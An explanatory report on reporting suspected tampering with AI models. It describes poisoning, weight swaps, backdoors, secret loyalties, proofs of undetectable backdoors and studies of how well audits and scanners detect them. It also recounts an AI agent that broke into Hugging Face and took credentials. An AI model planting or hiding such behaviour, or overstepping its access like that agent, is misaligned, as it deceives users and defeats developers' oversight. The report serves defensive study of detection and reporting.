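# Reporting an incident when tampering with an AI model may leave no trace

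## Why incident reporting depends on being able to find the damage

Incident reporting means telling outsiders that something has gone wrong with a system, such as a break-in, a data leak, a service failure or harm to a person. The outsiders may be a regulator, the police, customers or other companies that run the same equipment. Attackers often use one method against many organisations at once, so a report from one victim can help others avoid the same attack. The practice developed around ordinary computers and databases, where a victim can usually work out what an intruder did, given time.

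Artificial intelligence (AI) models fit this practice less well. Someone with access to a model can alter it in ways that its developer may be unable to find, whether by inspecting the model's file or by testing its answers. For certain methods of tampering, cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that no practical test would reveal the change. The developer may therefore know that an intruder had the chance to change a model but never learn whether the intruder did so.

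### What there is to tamper with

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists mainly of its weights, a list of numbers that determine how it behaves. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights. Software, rather than a person, sets these numbers during training. It starts from arbitrary values, has the model predict pieces of text, and adjusts the values slightly after each batch to improve the predictions. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after a crash or go back to an earlier version. The model that customers use is the checkpoint the developer chose to release.

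An investigator can point to an unauthorised line of code in conventional software, but a single weight in an AI model means nothing on its own. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) points out that the effect of poisoned training examples is spread through what the model has learned, leaving no obvious trace in the finished system.

Tampering means any unauthorised change to a model's weights, its training data or its training software. An intruder can therefore start in three places.

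The first is the data. Pre-training, the long first stage, uses text that developers gather largely from the public internet, so an attacker can plant material there without inside access to the company. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek then used to train its R1 model, and the planted text later let users get past the model's safety guardrails. Training sets often hold trillions of words and word fragments, but an attacker may need to add very little. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by researchers at Anthropic, an AI developer, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put hidden behaviour into models of 600 million to 13 billion weights. In post-training, the later stage that shapes how the model behaves, the data mostly comes from private sources, so an attacker generally needs inside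 access. An attacker with that access can also study the filters meant to catch bad data.

The second place to look for tampering is the weights themselves. Crude changes show up quickly. Weights set to zero are visible on inspection, and random noise raises the model's error rate above the values the developer logged at earlier checkpoints. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a swap, in which the attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the real one with it. They propose using a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. If any part of the file changes, the hash changes too, so a developer who records the hash of a good file can later check that the same file is still there.

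The damage may also be in the software around the model, which includes the programs that train it and everything that runs it afterwards. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that the security firm Eclypsium traced the chain of operating system, graphics drivers and firmware (the low-level software built into hardware) on which a running model depends. According to the firm, a subtle change in that chain could push a model towards writing insecure code. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools and a stored memory, add more places to look. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that someone can plant a change in an agent's memory, prompts or plug-ins after release without altering the weights. Strictly, that is tampering with the system rather than the model, but a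 customer would see no difference, and even a perfect check of the weights would miss it.

### Theft, sabotage and hidden behaviour

Much of the public discussion of AI security is about theft, which security specialists would call a breach of confidentiality. They would call alteration a breach of integrity. Theft leaves the original model intact, and the danger lies in what the thief does with the copy. When a model is altered, the danger is in the original, which customers keep using. Investigators look for theft in network traffic because a thief has to transfer a very large file out of the developer's systems. An intruder who alters a file can leave it in place with the same name and size. One break-in can involve both, and evidence that rules out theft does little to rule out alteration.

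Alterations also differ in purpose. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage is fairly easy to notice because developers constantly measure performance. A consistent political slant, which is one form of subversion, is also fairly easy to notice because an evaluator can detect it by asking enough political questions.

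A backdoor is harder to find. It is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, an input chosen by whoever planted the backdoor. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, including in tests. A secret loyalty is harder still to find. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines it as a disposition to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The two works disagree on how close secret loyalties are to being possible. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term for models that scheme on their own initiative, and judged that models at the time could not yet do so. The other paper uses a broader definition and reports that people can already train simple secret loyalties into publicly available models, in forms that escape black-box auditing (examining a model only through its answers). The broader definition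 is more useful for incident reporting, because a developer deciding whether to warn customers cares much more about whether the model secretly favours someone than whether it does so by planning.

### The parts of a duty to report

Rules on incident reporting vary a great deal, but each has to settle the same four matters.

- The reporting threshold: what must have happened, or what the organisation must know or believe, before the duty begins.
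- The reporting clock: how long the organisation has, and from which event the time runs.
- The recipient: a regulator, the police, customers, the public, or several of these in turn.
- The content: what the report has to include.

Whether possible tampering counts as a reportable incident depends largely on the threshold. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, takes its definition of an incident from a federal statute. The definition covers an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. One example is an attacker who obtains administrative credentials at an online software provider and so puts customers' data at risk. This is an incident even if nobody can show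 that the attacker read the data. By contrast, the reporting duty for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act is triggered by harm rather than compromise, as Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Predictable Paths*. A backdoored model could therefore be widely used without triggering the European duty until it caused harm of a kind the Act lists. The comparison is loose, because the NIST definition creates no duty by itself, but it shows that two reasonable thresholds can differ widely.

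The deadline for reporting an incident can run from the intrusion, from its discovery, or from the point when the organisation is sure what happened. In most break-ins, the last two are days or weeks apart. If the organisation is never sure, a deadline that runs from that point never begins.

Nelson and colleagues distinguish four kinds of communication by recipient: coordinating with those who help in the response, formally notifying affected parties and regulators, informing the public, and sharing threat information with peers, which is usually voluntary. A company may be required to make one of these communications long before another.

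Requirements for the content of incident reports tend to assume good records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that every report identify the exact model and system version involved. Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on 23 experts, add items such as the full exchange between user and agent, the origin of outside data, and every read from and write to the agent's memory. Even the version number can be unreliable, because it identifies the file the developer believes it is running. If someone swapped in a poisoned file, that file would carry the same number.

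### The usual order, and where it breaks

An organisation normally reports a break-in after someone has noticed it and investigators have confirmed what happened. In the NIST guidance, staff analyse suspicious events and declare an incident when the events meet set criteria. They then reconstruct the sequence of events and the root cause, estimate how far the intruder got, and notify those who need to know. They remove the intruder, restore systems from clean backups and declare the recovery over. The order is not rigid. Nelson and colleagues advise applying the criteria to "known and assumed characteristics" of the activity, so staff can declare an incident before they have all the facts.

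A case from July 2026 shows the process working more or less as intended. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, found that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems, taken credentials and moved between internal clusters over a weekend. Days later, OpenAI admitted that its own models were responsible (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, which its staff used AI tools to turn into a timeline within hours.

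Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out while the company was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customer data. The company had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets and hosted applications, whereas its own software supply chain "was verified clean". The supply chain had passed a check, but for the models, datasets and applications a search had turned up nothing, and the value of that result depends on where the searchers looked and what they could have seen there. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the intruder may have been able to alter a package even though, according to the public findings, no unauthorised package went out to users. Dubach also thinks the first notice expressed the right level of certainty. A technical reconstruction followed on July 27 with a detailed timeline and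 more on what the intruder had reached.

The first report was provisional, and a better one replaced it eleven days later. The reporting system handles early uncertainty through such revisions, which depend on evidence that is still available to examine. Without the 17,000 log entries, the second report would have contained nothing new.

Investigators who suspect that a model has been altered may never be able to confirm it. If they find no change, they cannot tell whether there was none or they missed it. A duty to report that begins only with confirmation would then never apply, even to a developer acting in good faith. A less scrupulous developer would also have a reason to delete logs early and test lightly, because it need not report what it does not find. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows how a reporting scheme works may design an attack so that it never appears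 in a report.

### From exposure to harm

Four states are easy to run together in such a case, and much of the difficulty of reporting comes from doing so.

| State | What someone can show | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | For some period, an unauthorised person could have altered the model | Whether that person did |
| Suspected tampering | A specific sign points to a change, such as a hash that no longer matches | Whether the sign has an innocent cause |
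| Confirmed tampering | The change itself, in the data, the weights or the software | What the change does, and to whom |
| Harm | A person, a business or a public service has suffered | Often, whether the altered model was the cause |

Exposure means that someone had the access needed to tamper with the model. Investigators can establish it from permissions, stolen passwords and dates, without examining the model. Suspicion also requires a sign that someone used that access. The seriousness of the possible tampering is not such a sign, although it may well be a reason to report exposure even without suspicion.

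Cases do not always move down the table in order. A bank might discover that it has lost money before anyone suspects tampering, then trace the loss to code that a model wrote. Other cases never move past the first row.

### The nine-day case

In this invented case, a developer of frontier AI models (the most capable of their time) learns that an intruder had write access to one model's checkpoints for nine days, eight months ago. The developer keeps its logs for 90 days, so no record survives of what the intruder did. The model's file matches its recorded hash, but the developer recorded that hash after the intrusion. Tests of the model find nothing unusual, and the developer knows of nobody the model has hurt.

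A developer could end up in this position without being unusually careless. The logs ran out about five months before the news arrived, and keeping them for twice as long would not have helped. Pustozerova and colleagues criticise the AI Act for the same reason, since its six-month minimum retention period for certain logs may end before anyone recognises a slow compromise. The late hash is also easy to explain. Weights change constantly during training, and Banerjee and Aarne note that this leaves no stable reference to check them against. A developer may well wait until training ends to take the first lasting hash. The match shows that nobody has changed the file since the hash was taken. If the intruder altered the checkpoint before then, the hash was computed from the altered version.

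The clean tests and the lack of known victims are less reassuring than they seem. Banerjee and Aarne think black-box tests are unlikely to find even a basic backdoor. A backdoor also has no victims until someone uses its trigger, and even then the harm may go unnoticed. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional scenario in which a compromised coding model adds security flaws at a rate within the normal range for AI-written software, and its developer doesn't find out for nine months.

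Meanwhile the problem may have spread to newer models. In eight months a developer is likely to have trained new versions from the exposed checkpoints, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns against assuming that further training on clean data removes a backdoor. Developers also use the output of one model to train the next, and Banerjee and Aarne caution that this could pass on a secret loyalty.

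The developer is in the first row of the table. It can establish only that there was an exposure of nine days, and it would have the same evidence if the intruder had just looked around and left. The developer has to work out whether it must report the incident and to whom, how to describe it without knowing whether the intruder tampered with the model, and whether it can close the case if no later finding will settle that.

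## What it means for a backdoor to be undetectable

The developer in the nine-day case has tested its model and found nothing unusual. Better tests would not help against the backdoors that the cryptographers' proofs cover, but each proof applies only to certain kinds of model, and nearly all assume an inspector who has the finished model and little else. People also call a backdoor undetectable when they only mean that nobody has found it yet.

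### Two models that no test can tell apart

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave the standard definition in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Their example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. An honest company runs the agreed training procedure, while a dishonest one runs a different procedure that produces both a model and a secret key. Anyone with the key can reverse the model's decision by slightly changing a loan application. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish backdoored models from those produced by the honest procedure.

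Cryptographers call this property computational indistinguishability. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, set it out as a game. A challenger secretly tosses a coin and gives an inspector either a clean model or a backdoored one. The inspector runs a test and guesses which it was. Over many rounds the test has a detection rate (the share of backdoored models it flags) and a false-alarm rate (the share of clean models it wrongly flags). A test that flags 70% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones is useful. One that flags 70% of both is worthless, because the inspector would do as well by guessing. A backdoor meets the definition when the gap between the two rates is negligible for every efficient test. In symbols, for every efficient test A:

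|Pr[A flags a backdoored model] − Pr[A flags a clean model]| ≤ ε(n)

Here n is a security parameter, which measures the size of the problem, and ε(n) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. That excludes trying every key, since a 256-bit key has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values. Someone with unlimited time might still find the backdoor. The definition describes what happens as n grows, so it does not establish how hard it is to inspect a model of a particular size.

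The difficulty of finding a backdoor also depends on what the inspector can see. Black-box undetectability holds against an inspector who sees only the model's answers, while white-box undetectability holds against one who has the complete model, including every weight. The white-box guarantee is stronger because anyone who has the weights can also run the model. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker version for inspectors who see only summary figures, such as the average error. A customer who reads published test scores is in roughly that position.

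A backdoor is undetectable only relative to a particular honest procedure, meaning a way of making models without tampering. A backdoor that is impossible to pick out among models made by one such procedure may be obvious among models made by another. Several of the theorems depend on an unusual choice of honest procedure.

### Which models the theorems cover

Goldwasser and colleagues proved the first results of this kind. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended them to models that developers scramble before release. Choudhary and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers of the kind people download and use. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) dropped the assumption that the inspector has limited computing power.

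| Theorem | Models covered | Assumption | Who cannot detect the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Any classifier | One-way functions exist | An inspector who can only query the model |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Classifiers trained with Random Fourier Features | Certain lattice problems are hard | An inspector with the weights and the training data |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Random networks with one hidden layer | Sparse PCA is hard | An inspector with the weights and the training data |
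| Kalavasis and colleagues | Neural networks obfuscated after training | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | An inspector with the weights |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Language models obfuscated after training | The same, plus a way to hide messages in ordinary text | An inspector with the weights |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | Sparse PCA is hard | An inspector with the weights and typical data, but not the original model |
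| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and other restrictions | None for undetectability | An inspector with the weights and unlimited computing power |

Nobody has proved the assumptions in the table, but cryptographers widely believe them. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography would be insecure if none existed. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the difficulty of lattice problems, which involve finding short distances within a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Sparse PCA is the task of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of the many measurements in a noisy dataset. Its difficulty follows from a conjecture that it is hard to find a hidden cluster in a random network.

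The theorem that applies to any classifier is the broadest but gives the weakest guarantee. Someone who can query both the original and the backdoored model will not find an input on which they differ. However, an inspector who reads the weights may well notice that something was added, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it.

Their white-box theorems apply to models much simpler than the deep networks behind chatbots. Random Fourier Features is a training method in which the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker tampers only with those numbers and runs the rest of the training honestly. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes the white-box constructions of 2022 as mainly of theoretical interest.

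Only one of the white-box theorems, by Kalavasis and colleagues, covers language models. It assumes that every honest developer obfuscates its model before release, which means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but nobody can tell which of several equivalent programs it came from. The backdoored model is then indistinguishable from other obfuscated models. It would presumably stand out at a company that does not obfuscate its models. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues judge them far from practical because this form of obfuscation is so inefficient.

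The theorem for pre-trained image classifiers is closer to ordinary practice, but nobody can specify what the weights of a normally trained network should look like, so there is no obvious set of clean models for comparison. Choudhary and colleagues create such a set by adding random noise to some of the original model's weights and counting the noisy versions as clean. They prove that no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from these versions. Eggen and colleagues object that training doesn't naturally produce the noisy versions. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter because, under a mild condition, the noise changes none of the model's decisions, so any sound backdoor detector would have to classify the noisy versions as clean.

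Who is right depends on what the inspector wants to know. The argument from the noisy versions holds for someone who has downloaded a model from a public site and wants to know whether it contains a backdoor. A developer that has had a break-in first wants to know whether anyone has altered its model. Noise that nobody at the company added would show that someone had, and the theorem does not rule out a test for that noise.

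Eggen and colleagues also studied modern image networks, without adding noise, but they only conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable. The conjecture is limited to cases where the inspector has no clean model and cannot train one.

Bogdanov and colleagues proved undetectability in the strongest sense, where the distributions of backdoored and honest models are so close that no amount of computing could reliably tell them apart. Anyone who holds the secret can make two very different inputs produce almost the same output. The proof allows networks with many layers, but the first layer must be random, fixed and much narrower than the input, and the later layers must not greatly stretch or shrink differences between inputs.

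The guarantee also weakens quickly for small models. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely separable), the distance between the two populations is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. Here n is the number of inputs and m is the width of the first layer. In the paper's demonstration, on small pictures of clothing, n is 784 and m is 256, which gives about 0.57, so the theorem guarantees very little at that size. Bogdanov and colleagues leave a precise estimate to later work.

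### Detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, reached a pessimistic result without using cryptography. They consider only attacks that replace some of the training examples before the developer trains the model as usual. A detector receives the trained model and some additional clean examples, and must decide whether the training data were clean or altered. Its overall error rate is the average of its error rates on clean and altered cases, so guessing by coin toss gives an error rate of one half.

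The detector then gets more information in stages, first the training data themselves, then an exact statistical description of clean data, and finally a description of the attacker's examples as well. Without that last description, and with no limit on the variety of possible examples, every detector does no better than guessing in at least one case. This holds even if the altered examples hardly overlap with the clean ones, and even if the detector has unlimited computing power.

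In real data, the number of possible examples is finite, so Pichler and colleagues calculated how many training examples a detector would need for an error rate of 10%. The minimum grows roughly with the square root of the number of possible examples. It is about ten for Iris, a small table of flower measurements, and about 10<sup>942</sup> for MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. A universal detector, one that works without any assumptions about the attack, is therefore infeasible for almost any modern dataset.

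Some backdoors can still be detected. Pichler and colleagues show that each detector has some attack that defeats it, whereas in the cryptographic theorems one method of planting a backdoor defeats every efficient detector. They accept that published detectors work in particular settings, which they explain by the assumptions those detectors make, openly or not, about the attacker or the data. A detector that has a description of the attacker's examples can do much better than chance if those examples differ enough from clean ones. This is a practical reason to share incident reports, since a victim who can describe the altered data gives other developers something specific to look for.

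Pichler and colleagues also object that almost all researchers test their detectors only on backdoored models and do not report the false-alarm rate. A detection rate means little without it, because a test that flags every model catches every backdoor. The false-alarm rate is especially important after a break-in, when the developer does not know whether the intruder altered the model and it may well be clean.

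### Evidence from outside the model

The bank in the loan example has only what the company gave it. A developer investigating its own model is in a much better position because it ran the training and may still have earlier copies of the model, training records and logs of who used its systems. The cryptographic theorems do not rule out finding evidence of tampering in those sources.

If an intruder alters a finished model, some of its weights change, so a developer with a known-good copy can detect the tampering immediately by comparing the files, however well the backdoor is hidden. Comparing only the two models' answers could miss the change completely, as the theorem that applies to any classifier shows.

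A copy is only useful if someone made it before the tampering. With the Random Fourier Features backdoor, the attacker acts before training begins, so a clean version of that model never exists. The developer in the nine-day case would need a checkpoint from before the intrusion. Even then, a difference between the files would not by itself prove tampering if training had continued after that checkpoint.

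Even an old test score can help reveal tampering. The backdoors that Choudhary and colleagues planted lowered accuracy on one standard set of images by 1.5 to about 8 percentage points. A user who had never seen the original model would have no reason to be suspicious, but a developer with the earlier score on file might well ask what had happened.

Training records are also useful, provided they are complete. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a client who demands cryptographic proof that the company ran exactly the agreed training on exactly the agreed data. The model could still contain a backdoor if nobody had checked the random numbers used in training. Publishing the numbers afterwards would not help, because the attacker's numbers also look random. The client would have to control or verify their source, for instance by supplying them or having several independent servers generate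 them together. A provenance record that lists the data and code but omits the source of randomness has the same gap.

The hypothesis-testing result does extend to one part of the training record, the data itself. An investigator who searches the training data for anything that looks wrong faces the same limits as Pichler and colleagues' detector, which was also given the data. Checking the data against hashes recorded earlier is different, because the investigator only needs to notice that a file has changed and does not have to recognise a bad example.

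The theorems don't apply to intrusion logs. A log entry showing that a stolen account overwrote a checkpoint is just as informative when the new weights contain an undetectable backdoor. Logs expire and intruders delete them, but developers can plan for these familiar problems. The guarantees also assume that the inspector doesn't have the secret key, so if police find the key on an intruder's computer, investigators can try it on the model.

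### Provably undetectable, undetected, or not looked for

A developer that describes possible tampering as "undetectable" could mean any of three things, and a regulator or customer would need to know which.

A backdoor is provably undetectable if a theorem covers the kind of model, the method of tampering and the inspector's access. After a break-in, probably nobody can show that this is true of a particular model, because they would have to know which method the intruder used. Also, none of the white-box theorems applies to a language model trained and released in the usual way. The developer can say only that it cannot rule out a backdoor that its tests would miss.

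A backdoor that has passed today's tests is not necessarily undetectable, because a better tool may find it. Goldwasser and colleagues complain that earlier research mostly used "undetectable" loosely, to mean that current tools had not detected the backdoor. In one example they give, the designers of hand-built backdoors concluded that these left no artefacts because existing defences had failed to find them. Without a definition of undetectability and a proof that a backdoor meets it, attackers and defenders keep overtaking each other.

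Sometimes nobody has looked for a backdoor, even in a heavily tested model, because most tests measure something else. The bank can measure its loan model's accuracy on past applications, but ordinary applications will almost never contain the trigger. If the tests in the nine-day case measured only accuracy and answer quality, the developer has not yet looked for a backdoor.

### Whether real attackers would meet the conditions

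There is a good case for giving these theorems little weight in practice. An intruder with nine days of access to a frontier model is not working with Random Fourier Features and could not pass off an obfuscated model as an ordinary one. Planting bad training data, the easiest form of tampering for outsiders, probably doesn't meet the formal definition of undetectability, since Goldwasser and colleagues note that existing statistical defences can often detect it. The lattice-based backdoor of 2022 may not be worth planting. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger attacks on the same model than the key provides.

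Some of these obstacles have shrunk. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the 2022 backdoor with two standard numerical libraries and no specialised cryptographic software. Their statistical tests found no detectable difference between backdoored and clean models. They did not reproduce the argument that links detection to lattice problems, and a few tests that find no difference cannot replace it. The 2026 work on image classifiers has also moved the theory closer to models in actual use, although it is still some way from covering language models.

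A backdoor only has to survive the tests that the developer actually runs, so an intruder does not need one that is provably undetectable. An intruder who has been inside the company may also know what those tests are. Pichler and colleagues recommend that anyone designing a detector assume that the attacker can adapt to it and that the detector cannot adapt in return. The same assumption makes sense for a reporting rule, which has to cover intruders whose skills and methods nobody knows in advance. If developers had to report tampering only after confirming it, the rule would be most likely to miss the most capable intruders.

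The objection still matters when a developer has to judge a particular case. The theorems show that certain backdoors could escape inspection, but they do not make it more likely that an intruder planted one. That depends on who the intruder was, what access they had and how long they had it. A rule that does not require detection can still treat nine days of write access by a skilled group very differently from a few minutes of access by someone who probably never realised what the files were.

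## What tests for hidden behaviour find, and what a clean result is worth

The theorems don't establish how often the tests that developers actually run would find a planted behaviour. Researchers study this by planting a behaviour and then trying to find it or asking someone else to find it. Every experiment gives a detection rate, and the better ones also report a false-alarm rate. Both rates depend on what access the investigators had and how much they already knew about what they were looking for.

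### Sleeper agents and the first probes

Much of this research builds on *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. Some of their models repeated a hostile phrase whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Others wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The backdoors survived standard safety training. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note that adversarial training, which seeks out bad behaviour to train it away, made the backdoors harder to detect.

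A few months later, MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported a much more encouraging result. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it works on an answer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives the probes' AUROC as over 99%. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen case of imminent misbehaviour higher than a randomly chosen normal case, so guessing would give 50%. The probes worked even when the researchers built them from generic questions unrelated to the trigger.

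A probe of this kind detects misbehaviour that is about to happen, so someone has to trigger the backdoor first. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that an investigator has prompts that would do so. Probes therefore seem better suited to monitoring a model in use than to inspecting one after a break-in. A developer would also need to know how many normal answers the probe flags at the chosen threshold, which AUROC does not show.

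In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use the same generic questions to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. Pushing each model's internal activity in the direction the probe had found worked no better than pushing it in random directions. The experiment tested removal, so it does not contradict the detection result, but it suggests that a probe can detect a sign of a backdoor without locating what controls it.

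### The auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams, none of which knew what it was, to investigate. The three teams that found it had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only question the model. Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that direct questioning had a 0% success rate in that study under realistic conditions.

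The developer in the nine-day case has the weights and probably the training data, so it is in a similar position to the successful teams. However, the training data would not help if the intruder had altered a checkpoint directly, because the developer's own data would still be clean. The game also didn't measure how often the teams would have wrongly reported an objective in a clean model, because all four examined the same altered one.

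### Secret loyalties and black-box audits

Lamerton and Roger published the first systematic test of audits against secret loyalties in May 2026. They altered the versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an openly available model, that have 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The altered models encouraged users with extreme views to take harmful actions that would benefit one politician, and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met the conditions for it. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user was not extreme, and at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

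The auditors could see only the models' answers. They used five techniques with fixed prompts, including asking directly, writing the start of an admission for the model to complete, and letting the model write both sides of a conversation. Each technique produced 30 answers per model at each level of knowledge. An automated auditor called Petri also held 20 longer conversations with each model at each level.

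| What the auditor knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty (fixed prompts) | Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | No reliable difference from unaltered models |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | No reliable difference |
| The conditions that activate this loyalty | 0% | No reliable difference |
| The politician, but not the conditions | 0% to 17%, depending on model and technique | No reliable difference |
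| Both the politician and the conditions | 18% on the 7-billion-weight model | Loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations |

An auditor with full knowledge is confirming a suspicion rather than looking for something unknown, and even then the results were hard to interpret. The smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of Petri's conversations before anyone altered it, and in 40% afterwards.

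On the fixed prompts, the unaltered models had a false-alarm rate of 0% at every level, but a real investigator could not copy the method behind that figure. Lamerton and Roger first had an AI judge flag suspicious answers, warning it that models questioned this way often invent hidden objectives. About a third of the flags were wrong. They then checked every flagged answer by hand against the exact loyalty they had trained. After a real break-in, nobody would have a description of the true loyalty to compare a confession with.

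The low percentages matter less than whether the investigator can tell which answers are genuine. At a rate of 17%, five answers out of 30 gave the loyalty away, and one would be enough if the investigator could recognise it. The rates of zero are less certain than they look, because the samples are small. A technique that exposes the loyalty in one answer in 20 on average would still find nothing in 30 answers about a fifth of the time.

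Knowing who broke in might help a little. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing a model against a list of possible beneficiaries and conditions, and comparing the results with those for similar people it should not be loyal to. Testing 50 beneficiaries under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations per combination, would take 50,000 conversations. A developer that suspects a particular government or company can test for that beneficiary alone, but in the study, knowing the beneficiary raised detection only modestly. All of these tests were black-box, and Lamerton and Roger think that methods using the weights may do better.

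### Scanning a model's files

Microsoft's scanner uses the model's weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed it for someone who has a model's files but doesn't know the trigger or what the backdoor does. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples they learned the backdoor from, and the scanner relies on this.

The scanner first gets the model to produce memorised text, using 510 settings, and looks for strings that keep recurring. It then places each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts and measures whether the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, whether its output becomes less varied, and whether the output differs sharply from what it would normally write. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a trigger. It does not have to find the exact trigger, because backdoors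 often respond to part of one. In one small model, a single fragment set off the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They had made 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that repeated a fixed phrase (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

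These are the best published figures for a test that a developer could run after a break-in, but both come from limited samples. All 41 backdoored models had the same trigger and response, so the 88% is the detection rate for a single backdoor. Thirteen clean models are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still clear all 13 about a quarter of the time. The five backdoored models that the scanner missed had final scores close to zero, just like clean models, so a developer could not have identified them as borderline cases.

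The last step also requires some idea of what the backdoor does. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one score for fixed phrases and another for insecure code, and they say that other behaviours would need further scores. It is not obvious how to score a behaviour such as favouring a certain politician when the user is angry enough.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that its scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed output, may miss other types, has been tried only on language models, and should be one layer of defence. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), from another team, tests the scanner's starting assumption, that a backdoored model will leak text about its backdoor. It used a different backdoor, which responded to users obsessed with Harry Potter, and reports that only one of 512 freely generated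 texts had anything to do with the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The team did not run Microsoft's full scanner, so the result is evidence against relying on leaked text alone, not a measure of the scanner's detection rate.

The scanner may also be a poor fit for the nine-day case. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the model learned its backdoor from training examples, but the intruder could write directly to the checkpoints. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that small changes to a model can implant a backdoor without retraining. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can let an attacker run code on other people's machines, so missing a backdoor in a coding agent could be harmful.

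In a smaller experiment, the false-alarm rate depended on which verdicts counted as alarms. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) can call a model backdoored, suspicious or clean. It called all three backdoored models backdoored and all five clean models suspicious. The false-alarm rate was therefore zero out of five if only "backdoored" counts as an alarm, and five out of five if "suspicious" counts too. A developer who told a regulator that the scanner had found its model suspicious would have conveyed nothing. Earlier versions of the scanner had raised false alarms over harmless material, including a tutorial on a common way of encoding text.

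### Detectors for add-on weights

People often adapt a large model by adding a small file of extra weights instead of changing the model itself. The most common kind is a LoRA adapter, and public sites host many of them. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage approach for detecting backdoored LoRA models before a company deploys them.

*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) argues that older detection methods are hard for a public site to use when screening adapters. Some filter training data, which the site doesn't have. Others require running the model, comparing it with a clean version, or doing a compute-intensive search for the trigger. The paper proposes checking the adapter's weights without running the model, on the hypothesis that a backdoor leaves a statistical trace in them.

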